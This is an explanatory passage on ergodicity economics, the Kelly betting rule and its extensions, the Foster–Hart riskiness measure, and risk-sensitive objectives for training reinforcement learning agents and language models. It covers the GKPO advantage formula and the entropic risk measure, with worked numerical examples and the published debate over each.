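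In a second experiment, the agent chose a share of its wealth to invest in an asset that either tripled the investment or cut it to a fifth. The program applied that share in each of up to 20 rounds, then gave the agent its total gain or loss as one reward. After 100,000 episodes, agents trained on single rounds invested roughly the share that maximizes expected wealth, which is either everything or nothing. Those trained on repeated rounds came close to the share that maximizes growth.

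The same policy has the highest expected wealth however many rounds are played. With even odds, investing everything for 20 rounds multiplies expected wealth by about 12,000. Almost two thirds of this expected wealth comes from runs with at least 19 wins, which happen about once in 50,000 episodes. Even if an agent always invested everything, it would see such a run only about twice during training. It learns mostly from typical runs, in which large stakes lose money. Verbruggen and colleagues likewise attribute the improvement to the typical outcomes that make up most of an agent's experience.

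The agent's caution therefore depends partly on how little it has seen. An agent that learned the expected return exactly would go back to staking everything. The PPO agent, which saw some very high returns, still staked too much. When the rare event is a disaster, such as a market crash, limited experience makes an agent reckless instead.

Verbruggen and colleagues tested only these two simple problems. When they asked one agent to learn the right share for every probability of winning, training was harder to stabilize and needed more episodes and longer games. In their tutorial, Baumann and colleagues describe all three approaches as starting points that have been tried only in simple environments. They also note that nobody has a well-founded measure of how non-ergodic a given task is, which makes it hard to know when an agent needs any of these approaches.

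### The dispute over expected utility

Peters and Gell-Mann use the coin toss to argue, much more broadly, that an average over parallel runs matters only if many players share their money or the process is ergodic. They propose that a rational person maximizes the growth of wealth over time, since a person lives through only one run. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) argues that taking ergodicity into account resolves many puzzles in economic theory. Supporters call this program ergodicity economics.

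Its main target is expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. In that theory, a utility function u gives the value a person places on each level of wealth W, and the person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, E[u(W)]. Someone who values every dollar equally stakes everything on the coin, while someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth stakes a quarter of their wealth.

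The theory does not specify the shape of u. London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics* presents the new approach as one possible explanation for that shape. When wealth compounds, changes in its logarithm are ergodic, so a person who wants growth over time behaves as if utility were logarithmic. If heads paid 50 cents and tails cost 40 cents however rich the player was, changes in wealth itself would be ergodic, and the same person would maximize expected wealth.

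The agents that learned to win the coin toss were still maximizing an expected value. Their rewards were changes in log wealth, which add up to ln W_T − ln W₀, so they were maximizing the expected logarithm of final wealth. This is expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. Expected utility theory can therefore describe the cautious player without using the concept of ergodicity. On this account, the reckless agent stakes everything because each extra dollar adds the same amount to its reward.

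Other utility functions also lead to caution. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* describes a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling what a person has and a 49 percent chance of losing it all. If utility is the square root of what the person has, the bet lowers expected utility from 1 to about 0.72, so the person declines.

Valuing gains linearly can also be consistent. According to the same comment, some utilitarians dislike diminishing utility because it implies that saving a life matters less when many other people have already been saved. An organization that counts every life equally might accept failure in most of its runs in exchange for a tiny chance of enormous success. Many people would find that choice unwise, but it doesn't depend on a mistake about averages.

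The average also matters when players share their wealth. Suppose 1,000 players toss separate coins, then pool their money and divide it equally after every round. After 100 rounds, each will almost certainly have about 100 to 170 times their starting wealth. A company with 1,000 trading agents could do the same by moving money between them, if their gains and losses were independent. If the agents all ran the same model and made the same trades, they would in effect be betting on one coin, so pooling would not reduce their risk.

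In *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reject the charge that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. They write that the theory ranks probability distributions and applies to a choice that one person makes once. The weighted average is a way of ranking options, and nobody has to receive it, over time or across parallel worlds.

They also construct a case in which choosing the process with the higher average growth rate would be a mistake. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. The first divides wealth by 1,000 in each round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent at the end. The second multiplies wealth by 10 with a probability of 99.99 percent in each round and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power of 200,000. More than 99.9 percent of the time, the person ends with $10 million. Almost everyone would choose the second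 process, yet its average growth rate is lower because the logarithm gives so much weight to the near-total loss.

Peters and Gell-Mann do say that their methods aren't meant for one-shot gambles. Over 100,000 rounds, the second process would almost certainly bring the disaster, and the growth rate would then rank the two processes correctly. But three rounds are too few for the growth rate to be a good guide, and it doesn't show how many rounds would be enough.

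*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares maximizing growth with maximizing expected utility for an investor who divides money between a stock fund and a safe asset. If stocks return 4 percentage points more than the safe asset on average and have a volatility of 20 percent, maximizing growth means putting everything into stocks. Under a common family of utility functions, maximizing expected utility means dividing that share by the investor's coefficient of risk aversion. The two approaches agree when the coefficient is 1 (logarithmic utility), but an investor with a coefficient of 4 puts only a quarter of the money into stocks.

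Toda accepts that this disagreement won't persuade anyone who already rejects expected utility. He mainly objects that ergodicity economics makes too few testable predictions. Standard theory can be applied to a person who earns, saves and spends over a lifetime, but Toda thinks a rule that only maximizes an investment's growth offers nothing comparable.

A similar argument took place in *Econ Journal Watch*. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, described ergodicity economics as the older theory of growth maximization with a new justification, and argued that no general theory of risky choice can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Peters and Baumann, replied that the critique rests on a theoretical misunderstanding and that laboratory experiments can distinguish the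 two theories. Ford and Kay (2024) responded that the reply had misread them and had not refuted their criticism.

Part of this dispute does not apply to machines. Baumann and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the ergodicity argument suits machines because it does not appeal to psychology. But a designer still has to decide whose wealth matters and over how many rounds. A learned transformation would make each of the 1,000 trading agents cautious even if the company pooled their results and wanted them to take larger risks.

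### The Copenhagen experiment

In 2021, David Meder, Oliver Hulme and colleagues published the best-known experiment on this question, which they ran in Copenhagen. If people have fixed utility functions, the same function should explain their attitude to risk whether money adds up or compounds. If they instead maximize growth over time, they should behave as though utility were linear when money adds up and logarithmic when it compounds. In *Expected Growth Criterion*, Lawson (2022) calls the result strong evidence that people adapt their utility functions to how wealth changes. Baumann and colleagues cite two later studies in support of the same view.

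Doctor and colleagues describe the design from a preliminary version. Participants received about $150 at the start of each of two treatments, and in each they made 312 choices between pairs of gambles with even odds. One treatment added or subtracted fixed sums, and the other multiplied the participant's money by some factor. At the end, the researchers picked 10 of the 312 rounds at random and paid out the combined result. Participants were more cautious when gains compounded.

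Doctor and colleagues object that the analysis treated every round as if participants received its result and could spend it. Participants received only the final sum, so a proper test of expected utility would have to work out how each choice changed the odds of each possible final sum. The experimenters also kept the final payment between zero and about $560 by replacing sequences that went outside this range, so the gains were neither purely additive nor purely compounding.

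The caution has another possible explanation. People find compounding hard to calculate and tend to underestimate exponential growth. Since participants couldn't work out the odds of their final payment, they may have disliked the greater uncertainty in the compounding treatment. That would make them cautious even if their utility functions had not changed.

Refuting expected utility theory would not by itself establish ergodicity economics. Doctor and colleagues note that economists have known for decades that people violate the theory, and that many now use alternatives such as prospect theory, in which people can overweight or underweight probabilities. The experiment compared growth maximization with a model labeled prospect theory, but Doctor and colleagues point out that this model left out probability weighting.

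## The Kelly rule: betting for long-run growth

The idea of judging bets by growth is much older than the dispute over ergodicity. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their wealth gamblers should bet to make it grow as fast as possible. The mathematician Edward Thorp, who later brought the rule to gamblers, recalls hearing of Kelly's paper in 1960 from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and using the rule to size bets at blackjack.

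### The Kelly fraction

Suppose a bet gains b dollars for each dollar staked with probability p, and loses a dollars for each dollar staked with probability q = 1 − p. A player who stakes a share f of their wealth multiplies it by 1 + bf after a win and by 1 − af after a loss. The growth rate is therefore

$$g(f)=p\ln(1+bf)+q\ln(1-af)$$

Raising the stake adds to growth when the player wins and subtracts from it when the player loses. At the best stake the two effects are equal, which gives the Kelly fraction f\*:

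$$\frac{pb}{1+bf}=\frac{qa}{1-af}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad f^*=\frac{p}{a}-\frac{q}{b}$$

If f\* is negative, the player should not bet. When a bet wins or loses an amount equal to the stake, a and b are both 1 and the formula becomes p − q.

For the coin that gains 50 percent of the stake or loses 40 percent, f\* is 0.5/0.4 − 0.5/0.5, or a quarter of the player's wealth. At that stake, heads multiplies wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9. One head and one tail together multiply it by 1.0125, so wealth grows by about 0.6 percent per round. At a stake of one half, heads and tails multiply wealth by 1.25 and 0.8, which cancel, so there is no long-run growth. Above one half, wealth shrinks in the long run.

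After 100 rounds at a quarter stake, the median player has 1.86 times their starting wealth and 69 percent of players are ahead. At full stakes, the median player has lost more than 99 percent of their starting wealth and only 14 percent of players are ahead. But the smaller stake also reduces the average from 131 times the starting wealth to about 3.5 times.

A player who follows the Kelly rule doesn't have to plan ahead. The amount each round adds to the logarithm of wealth doesn't depend on how rich the player is, so maximizing the expected logarithm one round ahead also maximizes it for the end of the game, even if the odds change between rounds. A myopic agent rewarded with the change in its log wealth therefore bets as well as a far-sighted one. This is no longer true if today's choice affects which bets the agent can make later, as it does when the delivery robot picks a route.

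### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before the bookmakers do. The wire sometimes reports the wrong winner. Staking everything on each report would maximize the gambler's expected capital, but a gambler who kept doing so would go broke with probability 1. If the wire is right 60 percent of the time and bets pay even money, betting the Kelly fraction, 20 percent of capital, doubles the gambler's capital about every 34 bets. Kelly's main interest was communication, and he showed that at fair odds, the highest possible growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, as Shannon had defined it.

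Kelly also compared two gamblers who each bet a fixed fraction of their money in a game that never ends. With probability 1, the one who uses the Kelly fraction eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. The proof covers only fixed fractions, and Kelly left open whether a strategy that reacts to past results could do better. The proof also assumes that the results are independent, that the gambler knows the probabilities, and that he can reinvest his winnings and vary his stake. Kelly noted that if the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should maximize his expected winnings instead.

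Maximizing growth can even require bets that lose money on average. Suppose three horses have chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and a winning one-dollar ticket returns 3, 3 and 2 dollars. Only the first horse is a good bet by itself. A gambler who backs only that horse should stake 25 percent of their money, which gives a growth rate of about 5.9 percent per race. Under Kelly's full procedure, the gambler stakes 30 percent on the first horse and 10 percent on the second, which raises growth to 6.9 percent. The ticket on the second horse returns only 90 cents per dollar on average, but it works as insurance because it pays when the main bet fails.

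In 1961, the statistician Leo Breiman closed the gap in Kelly's proof. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, he allowed the rival to use any strategy, including one that changes with every result. He considered independent plays of the same game, with a finite number of outcomes, known probabilities and money that the player can divide without limit. The rival's wealth divided by the Kelly player's then approaches some limit, and the expected value of that limit is at most 1. If the rival never risks losing everything on one result, and the rival's expected growth falls short of the maximum by amounts that add up to infinity, the Kelly player almost surely becomes infinitely richer by comparison. This applies to a rival who always stakes 24 percent on the coin instead of 25, though the difference may take an extremely long time to show.

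Breiman's other main result is that, in a favorable game, the Kelly strategy minimizes the expected time to reach a target amount, apart from a difference that vanishes as the target rises. For smaller targets, another strategy may be faster on average, but only by a bounded number of rounds. The proof needs a technical condition on the payoffs, which Breiman expected common games to meet.

The Kelly strategy can be a poor choice in a short game. Suppose a player must double their money in three tosses, betting at even money on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Staking the Kelly fraction of 20 percent each time gives the player no chance, since three wins in a row multiply wealth by only 1.73. Breiman's solution for short games gives a 64.8 percent chance. One plan that achieves this, but leaves the player broke if it fails, is to stake half the money on the first toss and then,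 on each later toss, just enough to reach the target, or everything if that isn't enough.

Breiman could not find the fastest strategy for reaching a given target, but he conjectured that it was to make Kelly bets whenever the player's money is below a certain threshold, and otherwise to bet enough to reach the target in one round. Hayes (2011) disproved this with a counterexample in *How Not to Win a Million Dollars*.

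The stake that gives the highest median wealth depends on the number of rounds. Long (2026), in *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events*, works out the case of three bets, each with a 60 percent chance of winning. At even money, the solution amounts to staking a third of the player's wealth each time, rather than the Kelly stake of a fifth. Long proves that the best choice for the median approaches the Kelly choice as the number of rounds grows.

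### The Foster–Hart rule

The Kelly rule requires a stake that the player can adjust, but many gambles come at a fixed size. Foster and Hart (2009), in *An Operational Measure of Riskiness*, developed a rule for accepting or rejecting such a gamble. Let g be the amount it gains or loses, and suppose that g is positive on average but can be negative. Its riskiness R is the level of wealth at which accepting it would leave the expected logarithm unchanged:

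$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(1+\frac{g}{R}\right)\right]=0$$

The rule is to reject the gamble whenever wealth is below R. R depends only on the gamble, so two people with very different attitudes to risk would calculate the same number.

Consider an even chance of gaining 120 or losing 100. The equation becomes

$$\left(1+\frac{120}{R}\right)\left(1-\frac{100}{R}\right)=1$$

and its solution is R = 600. With exactly 600, a win multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 5/6, which cancel out. With 400, the factors are 1.3 and 0.75, and one of each leaves the player with 390. A person with less than 600 should therefore refuse the gamble, although it gains 10 on average.

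Someone who follows the rule never accepts a gamble that lowers the expected logarithm of their wealth. If the gambles they meet are all scaled versions of a finite list, a single result can take only a limited share of their wealth. Under these conditions, the logarithm can't sink forever toward minus infinity, so their wealth has no chance of dwindling to zero. Foster and Hart also proved that a lower threshold would not be safe, because some sequence of gambles could bankrupt a person who used it.

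The rule sets a limit on risk, not a target. For this gamble, the Kelly fraction is one twelfth, so a Kelly bettor would want wealth of at least 1,200 before risking 100. With wealth of 600, the same loss is one sixth of the total, twice the Kelly fraction, and wealth does not grow in the long run. For any gamble with two equally likely outcomes, growth reaches zero at exactly twice the Kelly fraction.

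For some gambles, this protection against bankruptcy still lets a person risk nearly all their money. Riedel and Hellmann (2013), in *The Foster-Hart Measure of Riskiness for General Gambles*, found that the defining equation has no solution for many gambles with a continuous range of outcomes. Suppose every result between a loss of 100 and a gain of 200 is equally likely. Taking the gamble raises the expected logarithm of wealth even for someone who has barely more than 100, so no level of wealth makes the expected change zero. Riedel and Hellmann define the riskiness of such a gamble as its largest possible loss, and prove that the extended measure still prevents bankruptcy when gambles repeat forever. But a person with just over 100 could then accept this gamble and have about a 1 in 300 chance of losing at least 99 percent of their money.

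### Drawdowns and half Kelly

A Kelly player faces a similar problem, because a loss can be devastating without being total. The argument behind Lundberg's bound for insurers also gives an upper limit on the probability of such a loss. At the Kelly fraction, the average of 1 divided by the growth factor is exactly 1. For the coin, the two values are 1/1.125 and 1/0.9, or about 0.889 and 1.111. The expected value of 1 divided by wealth therefore never changes. If wealth falls to a share x of where it started, 1 divided by wealth rises to 1/x times its initial value, and the probability that this ever happens is at most x.

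When each bet is small, the probability is close to this limit. A player who bets the full Kelly fraction forever therefore has about a 1 in 2 chance of their wealth falling to half its starting level at some point, and about a 1 in 10 chance of it falling to a tenth.

The usual reply is to stake less. If a player stakes c times the Kelly fraction and each bet is small, then approximately

$$\frac{\text{growth rate}}{\text{highest growth rate}}=2c-c^2,\qquad P(\text{wealth ever falls to share }x)=x^{\,2/c-1}$$

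The second formula holds for c up to 2, where growth reaches zero.

| Stake, as a multiple of Kelly | Share of the highest growth rate | Chance of ever falling to half | Chance of ever falling to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 79% | 46% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Betting half the Kelly fraction reduces the growth rate by a quarter and lowers the chance that the bankroll ever falls to half its starting value from 1/2 to 1/8. Betting one and a half times the Kelly fraction reduces growth by the same amount but makes deep losses more likely, so a player who cares only about growth and drawdowns has no reason to bet more than the full Kelly fraction.

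These probabilities measure losses from the starting point. A player who keeps betting forever will eventually lose half their wealth from some later peak, even at half Kelly, because each new peak brings another chance of a long losing streak. That loss would ruin a fund whose clients withdraw their money after a 50 percent fall. If the fund can adjust its stakes after every result, it could avoid this by setting aside half of its highest wealth so far and applying the Kelly fraction only to the rest, though it would grow more slowly.

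### Overestimated odds

A player who overestimates the odds stakes too much. Suppose someone believes a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and stakes 20 percent of their wealth on heads at even money. If the true figure is 53 percent, the Kelly fraction is 6 percent. The player is staking more than three times that, so their wealth shrinks by about 0.8 percent per toss, even though every toss is favorable.

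Half Kelly protects against this kind of mistake too. If the same player staked 10 percent, their wealth would still grow by about 0.1 percent per toss. For small bets, half Kelly keeps wealth growing as long as the true Kelly fraction is more than a quarter of the estimated one. Betting too little reduces growth less than betting too much, since staking half the right amount loses a quarter of the growth and staking twice the right amount loses all of it.

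A fixed discount is not enough if the estimate leaves out a disaster entirely. Imagine a trader who sells insurance against a market crash. In a normal month the trader gains 1 percent of the money committed, and in a crash loses all of it. If crashes come once in 200 months on average, the Kelly fraction is

$$\frac{0.995}{1}-\frac{0.005}{0.01}=0.495$$

If the trader has no record of a crash and estimates its chance as zero, the formula gives a bet of 100 percent of wealth. The trader then loses everything in the first crash. A trader betting half Kelly would still lose half.

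The trader could instead use the highest crash rate that is plausible given the record. By the rule of three, 120 months without a crash are compatible with a rate as high as 2.5 percent per month. The trade loses money on average once the rate exceeds about 1 percent, so the trader should stake nothing. By this standard, the trader would need about 25 years without a crash to justify any stake. This method may be too cautious, and it assumes that the coming years will resemble the past ones, but it prevents the trader from making an enormous bet based on a short record without crashes.

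### A coin with known odds

People can choose bad stakes even when they know the odds. In 2016 the investor Victor Haghani and the economist Richard Dewey reported an experiment in which 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, received $25 to bet on a simulated coin for half an hour. The experimenters told them the coin would land heads 60 percent of the time. Players could stake any amount up to their whole balance on each flip, bets paid even money, and players kept their final balance up to $250.

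The Kelly fraction here is 20 percent. Elm Wealth (2016), the investment firm Haghani founded, explains that a larger stake raises the expected value of the game but skews the outcomes so much that a risk-averse player would stay well below 100 percent. At 20 percent, a typical player would reach the limit after about 115 tosses, and there was time for around 300. Haghani and Dewey calculated that about 95 percent of players should have reached the limit by betting a constant 10 to 20 percent.

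Only 21 percent did, while 28 percent went broke. Eighteen people staked their whole balance on a single toss at some point, and about two thirds bet on tails at least once. Few participants had heard of the Kelly rule. They were betting small sums they had been given, so some may have gambled for fun. Still, the experiment shows that people can go broke even with favorable odds and full information. Language models also often fail to apply the rule, even when they can state it.

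### Is growth the right aim?

In several papers, including one from 1979, the economist Paul Samuelson argued that a strategy isn't better just because it almost surely ends up ahead. He accepted the theorems, but saw no reason for a person who doesn't value money logarithmically to act as if they did, however long the game lasts.

The coin illustrates his point. After 100 rounds, a player who stakes a quarter of their wealth each round is richer than one who stakes everything in about 96 percent of runs. In the other 4 percent, the player who stakes everything is ahead, sometimes by so much that someone who values every dollar equally would still prefer full stakes, however long the game. A more cautious person would stake less than the Kelly fraction. For example, if their utility is −1/W, where W is wealth, the best stake is about 12.5 percent, half the Kelly fraction, in every round,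 however long the game.

Kelly anticipated part of this objection. He conceded that if the game stops after a known number of bets, the right stake depends on how much the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. He based his own argument on the law of large numbers, not on how gamblers value money. Elm Wealth, by contrast, describes the formula as implicitly assuming logarithmic utility. Both descriptions fit the mathematics, but the law of large numbers only establishes what will probably happen, not how much weight to give unlikely outcomes.

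Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give most of his money away, used this gap to argue for betting more than Kelly. In a Twitter thread in December 2020, he considered a one-time bet with a 10 percent chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Someone with $100,000 would stake about $10,000 under the Kelly rule. Bankman-Fried wrote that he would stake about $50,000, because his utility was closer to linear than logarithmic. A large donation can help about as many people per dollar as a small one, so the value of extra money may fall more slowly for a donor than for a consumer.

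The argument is strongest for a small donor among many. If thousands of donors make independent bets and support the same causes, their results average out, just as pooling protects players of the coin toss. It is weaker for a donor who supplies a large share of a cause's funding, since there may be no one to replace the money if the bet fails.

Repeating the bet makes the problem worse. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 percent chance of ending it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play it again and again. After ten rounds, the expected value is 22 percent higher than at the start, but the chance that the world has survived is only about 1 in 840. FTX collapsed later that year, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. FTX had used its customers' money, so the loss fell mainly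 on people who had not agreed to the risk, and the collapse is not a clean test of his argument about his own wealth.

### Losses without a size

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a Kelly player will never accept a chance of losing everything, no matter how small the chance or how large the prize. But if every option carries some risk of ruin, the rule can't choose between them. Suppose the delivery robot's safe route carries a one-in-a-billion chance of destruction and the crowded route a 1 percent chance. If destruction counts as zero wealth, the expected logarithm is minus infinity on both routes.

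Gamblers avoid this problem by staking only part of their money, but the robot can't put only part of itself at risk when it crosses the crowd. The Foster–Hart rule doesn't need an adjustable stake, but it rejects any gamble that could take everything. It also needs a loss of a definite size, and an injury to a pedestrian isn't a share of the robot's wealth.

A designer can make the choice possible by treating ruin as very low wealth instead of zero wealth. If destruction leaves the robot with a millionth of its value, the logarithm falls by about 13.8, a large but finite drop. The robot then prefers the safe route if the risky route's advantages are small enough. But the designer has again assigned ruin a fixed penalty, which a large enough gain can outweigh.

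### Generalised Kelly Policy Optimisation

The same infinity causes trouble when engineers train a language model to manage money. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, address it with Generalised Kelly Policy Optimisation (GKPO). When training Avalon-M1-Mini, they used GKPO in environments with long-term goals, such as maximizing wealth, where they wanted more caution. Most of the 147 training environments used a different objective.

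In this kind of training, the model attempts the same task several times. The program gives each run an advantage, a number that sets how much training raises the probability of that run's actions, or lowers it if the number is negative. Let Xᵢ be the factor by which run i multiplied its starting wealth. A pure Kelly advantage is the logarithm of Xᵢ minus the group's average logarithm. A run that ends with nothing gets an advantage of minus infinity, and a run that ends with almost nothing can dominate the update.

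GKPO replaces the logarithm with a power of wealth. For a group of K runs, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\frac{X_i^{\beta}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}X_j^{\beta}}-1\right]$$

where β is a number between 0 and 1. Zarov and colleagues derive this by asking how to shift weight toward the runs with the highest log returns, while paying a penalty for moving away from equal weights. The best weights are proportional to Xᵢ to the power β, and the advantage measures how far each run's weight has moved from an equal share.

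At β = 1, the formula gives the risk-neutral advantage, which compares each run's wealth with the group's average wealth. As β approaches 0, the formula approaches the Kelly advantage, because Xᵢ to the power β is then nearly 1 + β ln Xᵢ. For any β above 0, the fraction in the brackets can't be negative, so the advantage can't fall below −1/β.

Zarov and colleagues set β to 0.2582, which puts the floor at about −3.87. They chose this floor to match the lowest advantage possible under GRPO, a widely used training method, with groups of 16 runs. They then multiplied the advantages by a constant, usually between 2 and 6, to bring their typical size in line with GRPO's also.

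Take four runs that multiply their wealth by 4, 1, 1 and 0.01, before any such scaling.

| Final wealth, as a multiple of the start | Risk-neutral (β = 1) | GKPO (β = 0.2582) | Kelly (β → 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.66 | 2.06 | 2.19 |
| 1 | −0.33 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.33 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −2.61 | −3.80 |

Under the risk-neutral advantage, the lucky run raises the average to about 1.5, so training discourages the two runs that broke even. The run that lost 99 percent gets a penalty smaller than the lucky run's reward. Under Kelly, the near-total loss lowers the average logarithm, so training encourages the runs that broke even. GKPO also encourages them, but less strongly. If the last run had lost everything, its advantage would be −1 under the risk-neutral method, −3.87 under GKPO and minus infinity under Kelly.

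In large groups, training with GKPO amounts to maximizing the average of wealth to the power β. This objective is less cautious than the Kelly rule. On the coin that gains 50 or loses 40 percent, the best stake would be about 34 percent of wealth instead of 25. Wealth would still grow, but for a long series of small bets, the chance of ever falling to half its starting value would be about 70 percent.

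The floor also makes the penalty for total ruin finite. Suppose an agent can either keep its wealth or take a single gamble that will quadruple it or wipe it out. An agent that maximized this objective would take the gamble whenever the chance of winning exceeded 70 percent. A risk-neutral agent would take it above 25 percent, and a Kelly agent would never take it. GKPO therefore solves a problem in training by weakening the absolute refusal to risk ruin that makes the Kelly rule safe.

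No choice of β can penalize a disaster that doesn't happen in any of the runs. If a crash happens in 1 run out of 2,000, more than 99 percent of groups of 16 contain no crash, and in those groups the runs that took the most profitable risks get the highest advantages.

Zarov and colleagues show that GKPO ranks training runs much as the Kelly advantage does, with a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for GRPO. This confirms the formula behaves as intended, but it isn't evidence about ruin. The closest evidence comes from KellyBench, which tests how a model manages a betting bankroll over a long series of decisions. Working alone, Avalon-M1-Mini lost about 4 percent of its money, while Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia trained from the same base, lost about 99 percent.

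The two models differ in far more than GKPO, including their training tasks and the software they ran in during the test. Zarov and colleagues don't report a version of Avalon-M1-Mini trained on the same tasks with GRPO or a risk-neutral objective instead, so their results don't isolate GKPO's effect on ruin. They plan a separate report on the method. Team size also made a large difference. When the same trained model worked with up to eight hired copies of itself, it lost about 23 percent.

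## Risk-sensitive learning: giving bad outcomes more weight

The Kelly rule values wealth by its logarithm, which suits gains that compound. But many agents collect rewards that add up instead, and their totals can be negative, where the logarithm is undefined. For these agents, researchers often replace the expected return with a risk measure, a formula that reduces the possible returns to one number and gives the bad ones extra weight. The entropic risk measure and conditional value at risk (CVaR) are especially common.

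For example, an agent might have to choose between a sure 80 points and a gamble with a 99 percent chance of 100 points and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The gamble averages 99 points, so an agent that maximizes expected return takes it.

### The entropic risk measure

Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced this measure to Markov decision processes in 1972. For a random return G, it is

$$\rho_\eta(G)=-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\eta G}\right]$$

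The positive number η is the agent's risk aversion. The exponential is largest for the lowest returns, so the average gives them the most weight, and the logarithm converts the result back into points. The measure is the guaranteed number of points that the agent would value as much as the gamble. Maximizing it is the same as maximizing expected utility with the exponential utility function −e^(−ηG). The measure approaches the ordinary average as η approaches 0, and the worst possible return as η grows.

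At η = 0.01, the agent values the gamble at 98.3 points and takes it. At η = 0.1, the agent values the gamble at 46 points and prefers the sure 80. Its preference switches near η = 0.052.

For small η, the measure is roughly the mean minus η/2 times the variance. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) uses this expansion to relate the measure to older methods. The approximation is poor for rare disasters. At η = 0.052, it values the gamble at 96 points, but the exact value is about 80.

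The entropic measure also limits how much a prize can make up for a disaster. If a gamble pays nothing with probability p, its value can't exceed ln(1/p)/η, however large the prize. At η = 0.06 and a 1 percent chance of nothing, this ceiling is 77 points, so the agent would keep its sure 80 even if the prize were a million. If the chance of nothing falls to 1 in 1,000, the ceiling rises to 115 points, and the agent would take the gamble for a large enough prize.

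The measure has a Bellman equation much like the ordinary one. If r is the next reward and s′ the next state, then without discounting

$$V(s)=\max_a\left\{-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\eta\left(r+V(s')\right)}\right]\right\}$$

This works because the exponential of a sum is a product. Rewards the agent has already earned multiply every option by the same factor, so they can't change which option is best. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that no other nonlinear risk measure of this kind has such an equation.

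Ignoring past earnings is a drawback when gains compound. In the last round of the coin toss that gains 50 percent or loses 40 percent of the stake, an agent with η = 0.01 would stake about 25 points whether it had 100 or 10,000, and it would stake everything if it had only 25.

Discounting causes a different problem, because it shrinks the agent's aversion to later gambles along with the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, that aversion halves about every 69 steps. Recursive entropic risk avoids this by applying the same η at every step, but the result is no longer the entropic risk of the total discounted return. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how much data this version needs when a learner can sample any state and action in a simulator, and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive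 Entropic Risk* (2026) studies how much it needs when the learner has only a fixed record of past experience.

The exponentials can also be too large or too small for a computer to store. Learning E[e^(−ηG)] directly, without the logarithm, simplifies the equations, and *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) uses this approach. But a delivery robot that expects 8,000 points would then have to store e^(−416) at η = 0.052, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The value for 7,000 points also rounds to zero, so the two become indistinguishable. At −8,000 points, the number is too large to store.

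*Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) notes that the usual training error for exponential values becomes unstable when the values are large. The remedy it proposes comes from a measure of the distance between two positive numbers. Applied to exponentials of the estimate V and the observed return G, it gives the error

$$e^{\eta(V-G)}-\eta(V-G)-1$$

The average error is lowest when V equals the entropic value of G. The error depends only on the difference between V and G, so a robot scoring thousands of points causes no trouble by itself. But if V greatly overestimates G, the exponential can still be enormous.

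### Riskiness and ruin

The entropic measure has a direct link to the probability of ruin. An insurer's adjustment coefficient R satisfies E[e^(−RX)] = 1, where X is the insurer's net gain between one claim and the next. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so

$$\rho_R(X)=0$$

The adjustment coefficient is therefore the degree of risk aversion, η, at which an insurer is indifferent between taking on one such stretch of business and declining it. An insurer with a lower η would take the business, and one with a higher η would decline it.

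Aumann and Serrano (2007), in *An Economic Index of Riskiness*, arrived at the same number from economics. They wanted a measure of a gamble's riskiness that doesn't depend on who takes it, and they required two properties. Doubling every gain and loss should double the riskiness. And if a more risk-averse person accepts the riskier of two gambles, a less risk-averse person should accept the safer one. They proved that the only index with both properties, up to the choice of unit, is 1/η, where η is the value at which the gamble is worth zero. Meilijson (2008), in *On the adjustment coefficient, drawdowns and Lundberg-type bounds for random walk*, points out that this index is the reciprocal of the adjustment coefficient.

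A one-unit bet with a 51 percent chance of winning has an R of ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04, and a riskiness of 25 units. For a gambler with 10 units of capital, Lundberg's bound e^(−Ru) is 67 percent, which is also the exact probability of ruin.

The index does not measure how much capital a person needs to survive one loss. A gamble that gains 100 with a 99.9 percent chance and otherwise loses 100 has a riskiness of only 14.5, although someone with less than 100 couldn't cover the loss. The Foster–Hart rule would require more than 100. For an even chance of gaining 120 or losing 100, the two measures are close, with the index at 602 and the Foster–Hart figure at 600.

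Aumann and Serrano also show that repeating a gamble independently leaves its riskiness unchanged. An agent with a fixed η that refuses a single play of a gamble will therefore refuse a package of 1,000 independent plays, even when the package is almost certain to make money.

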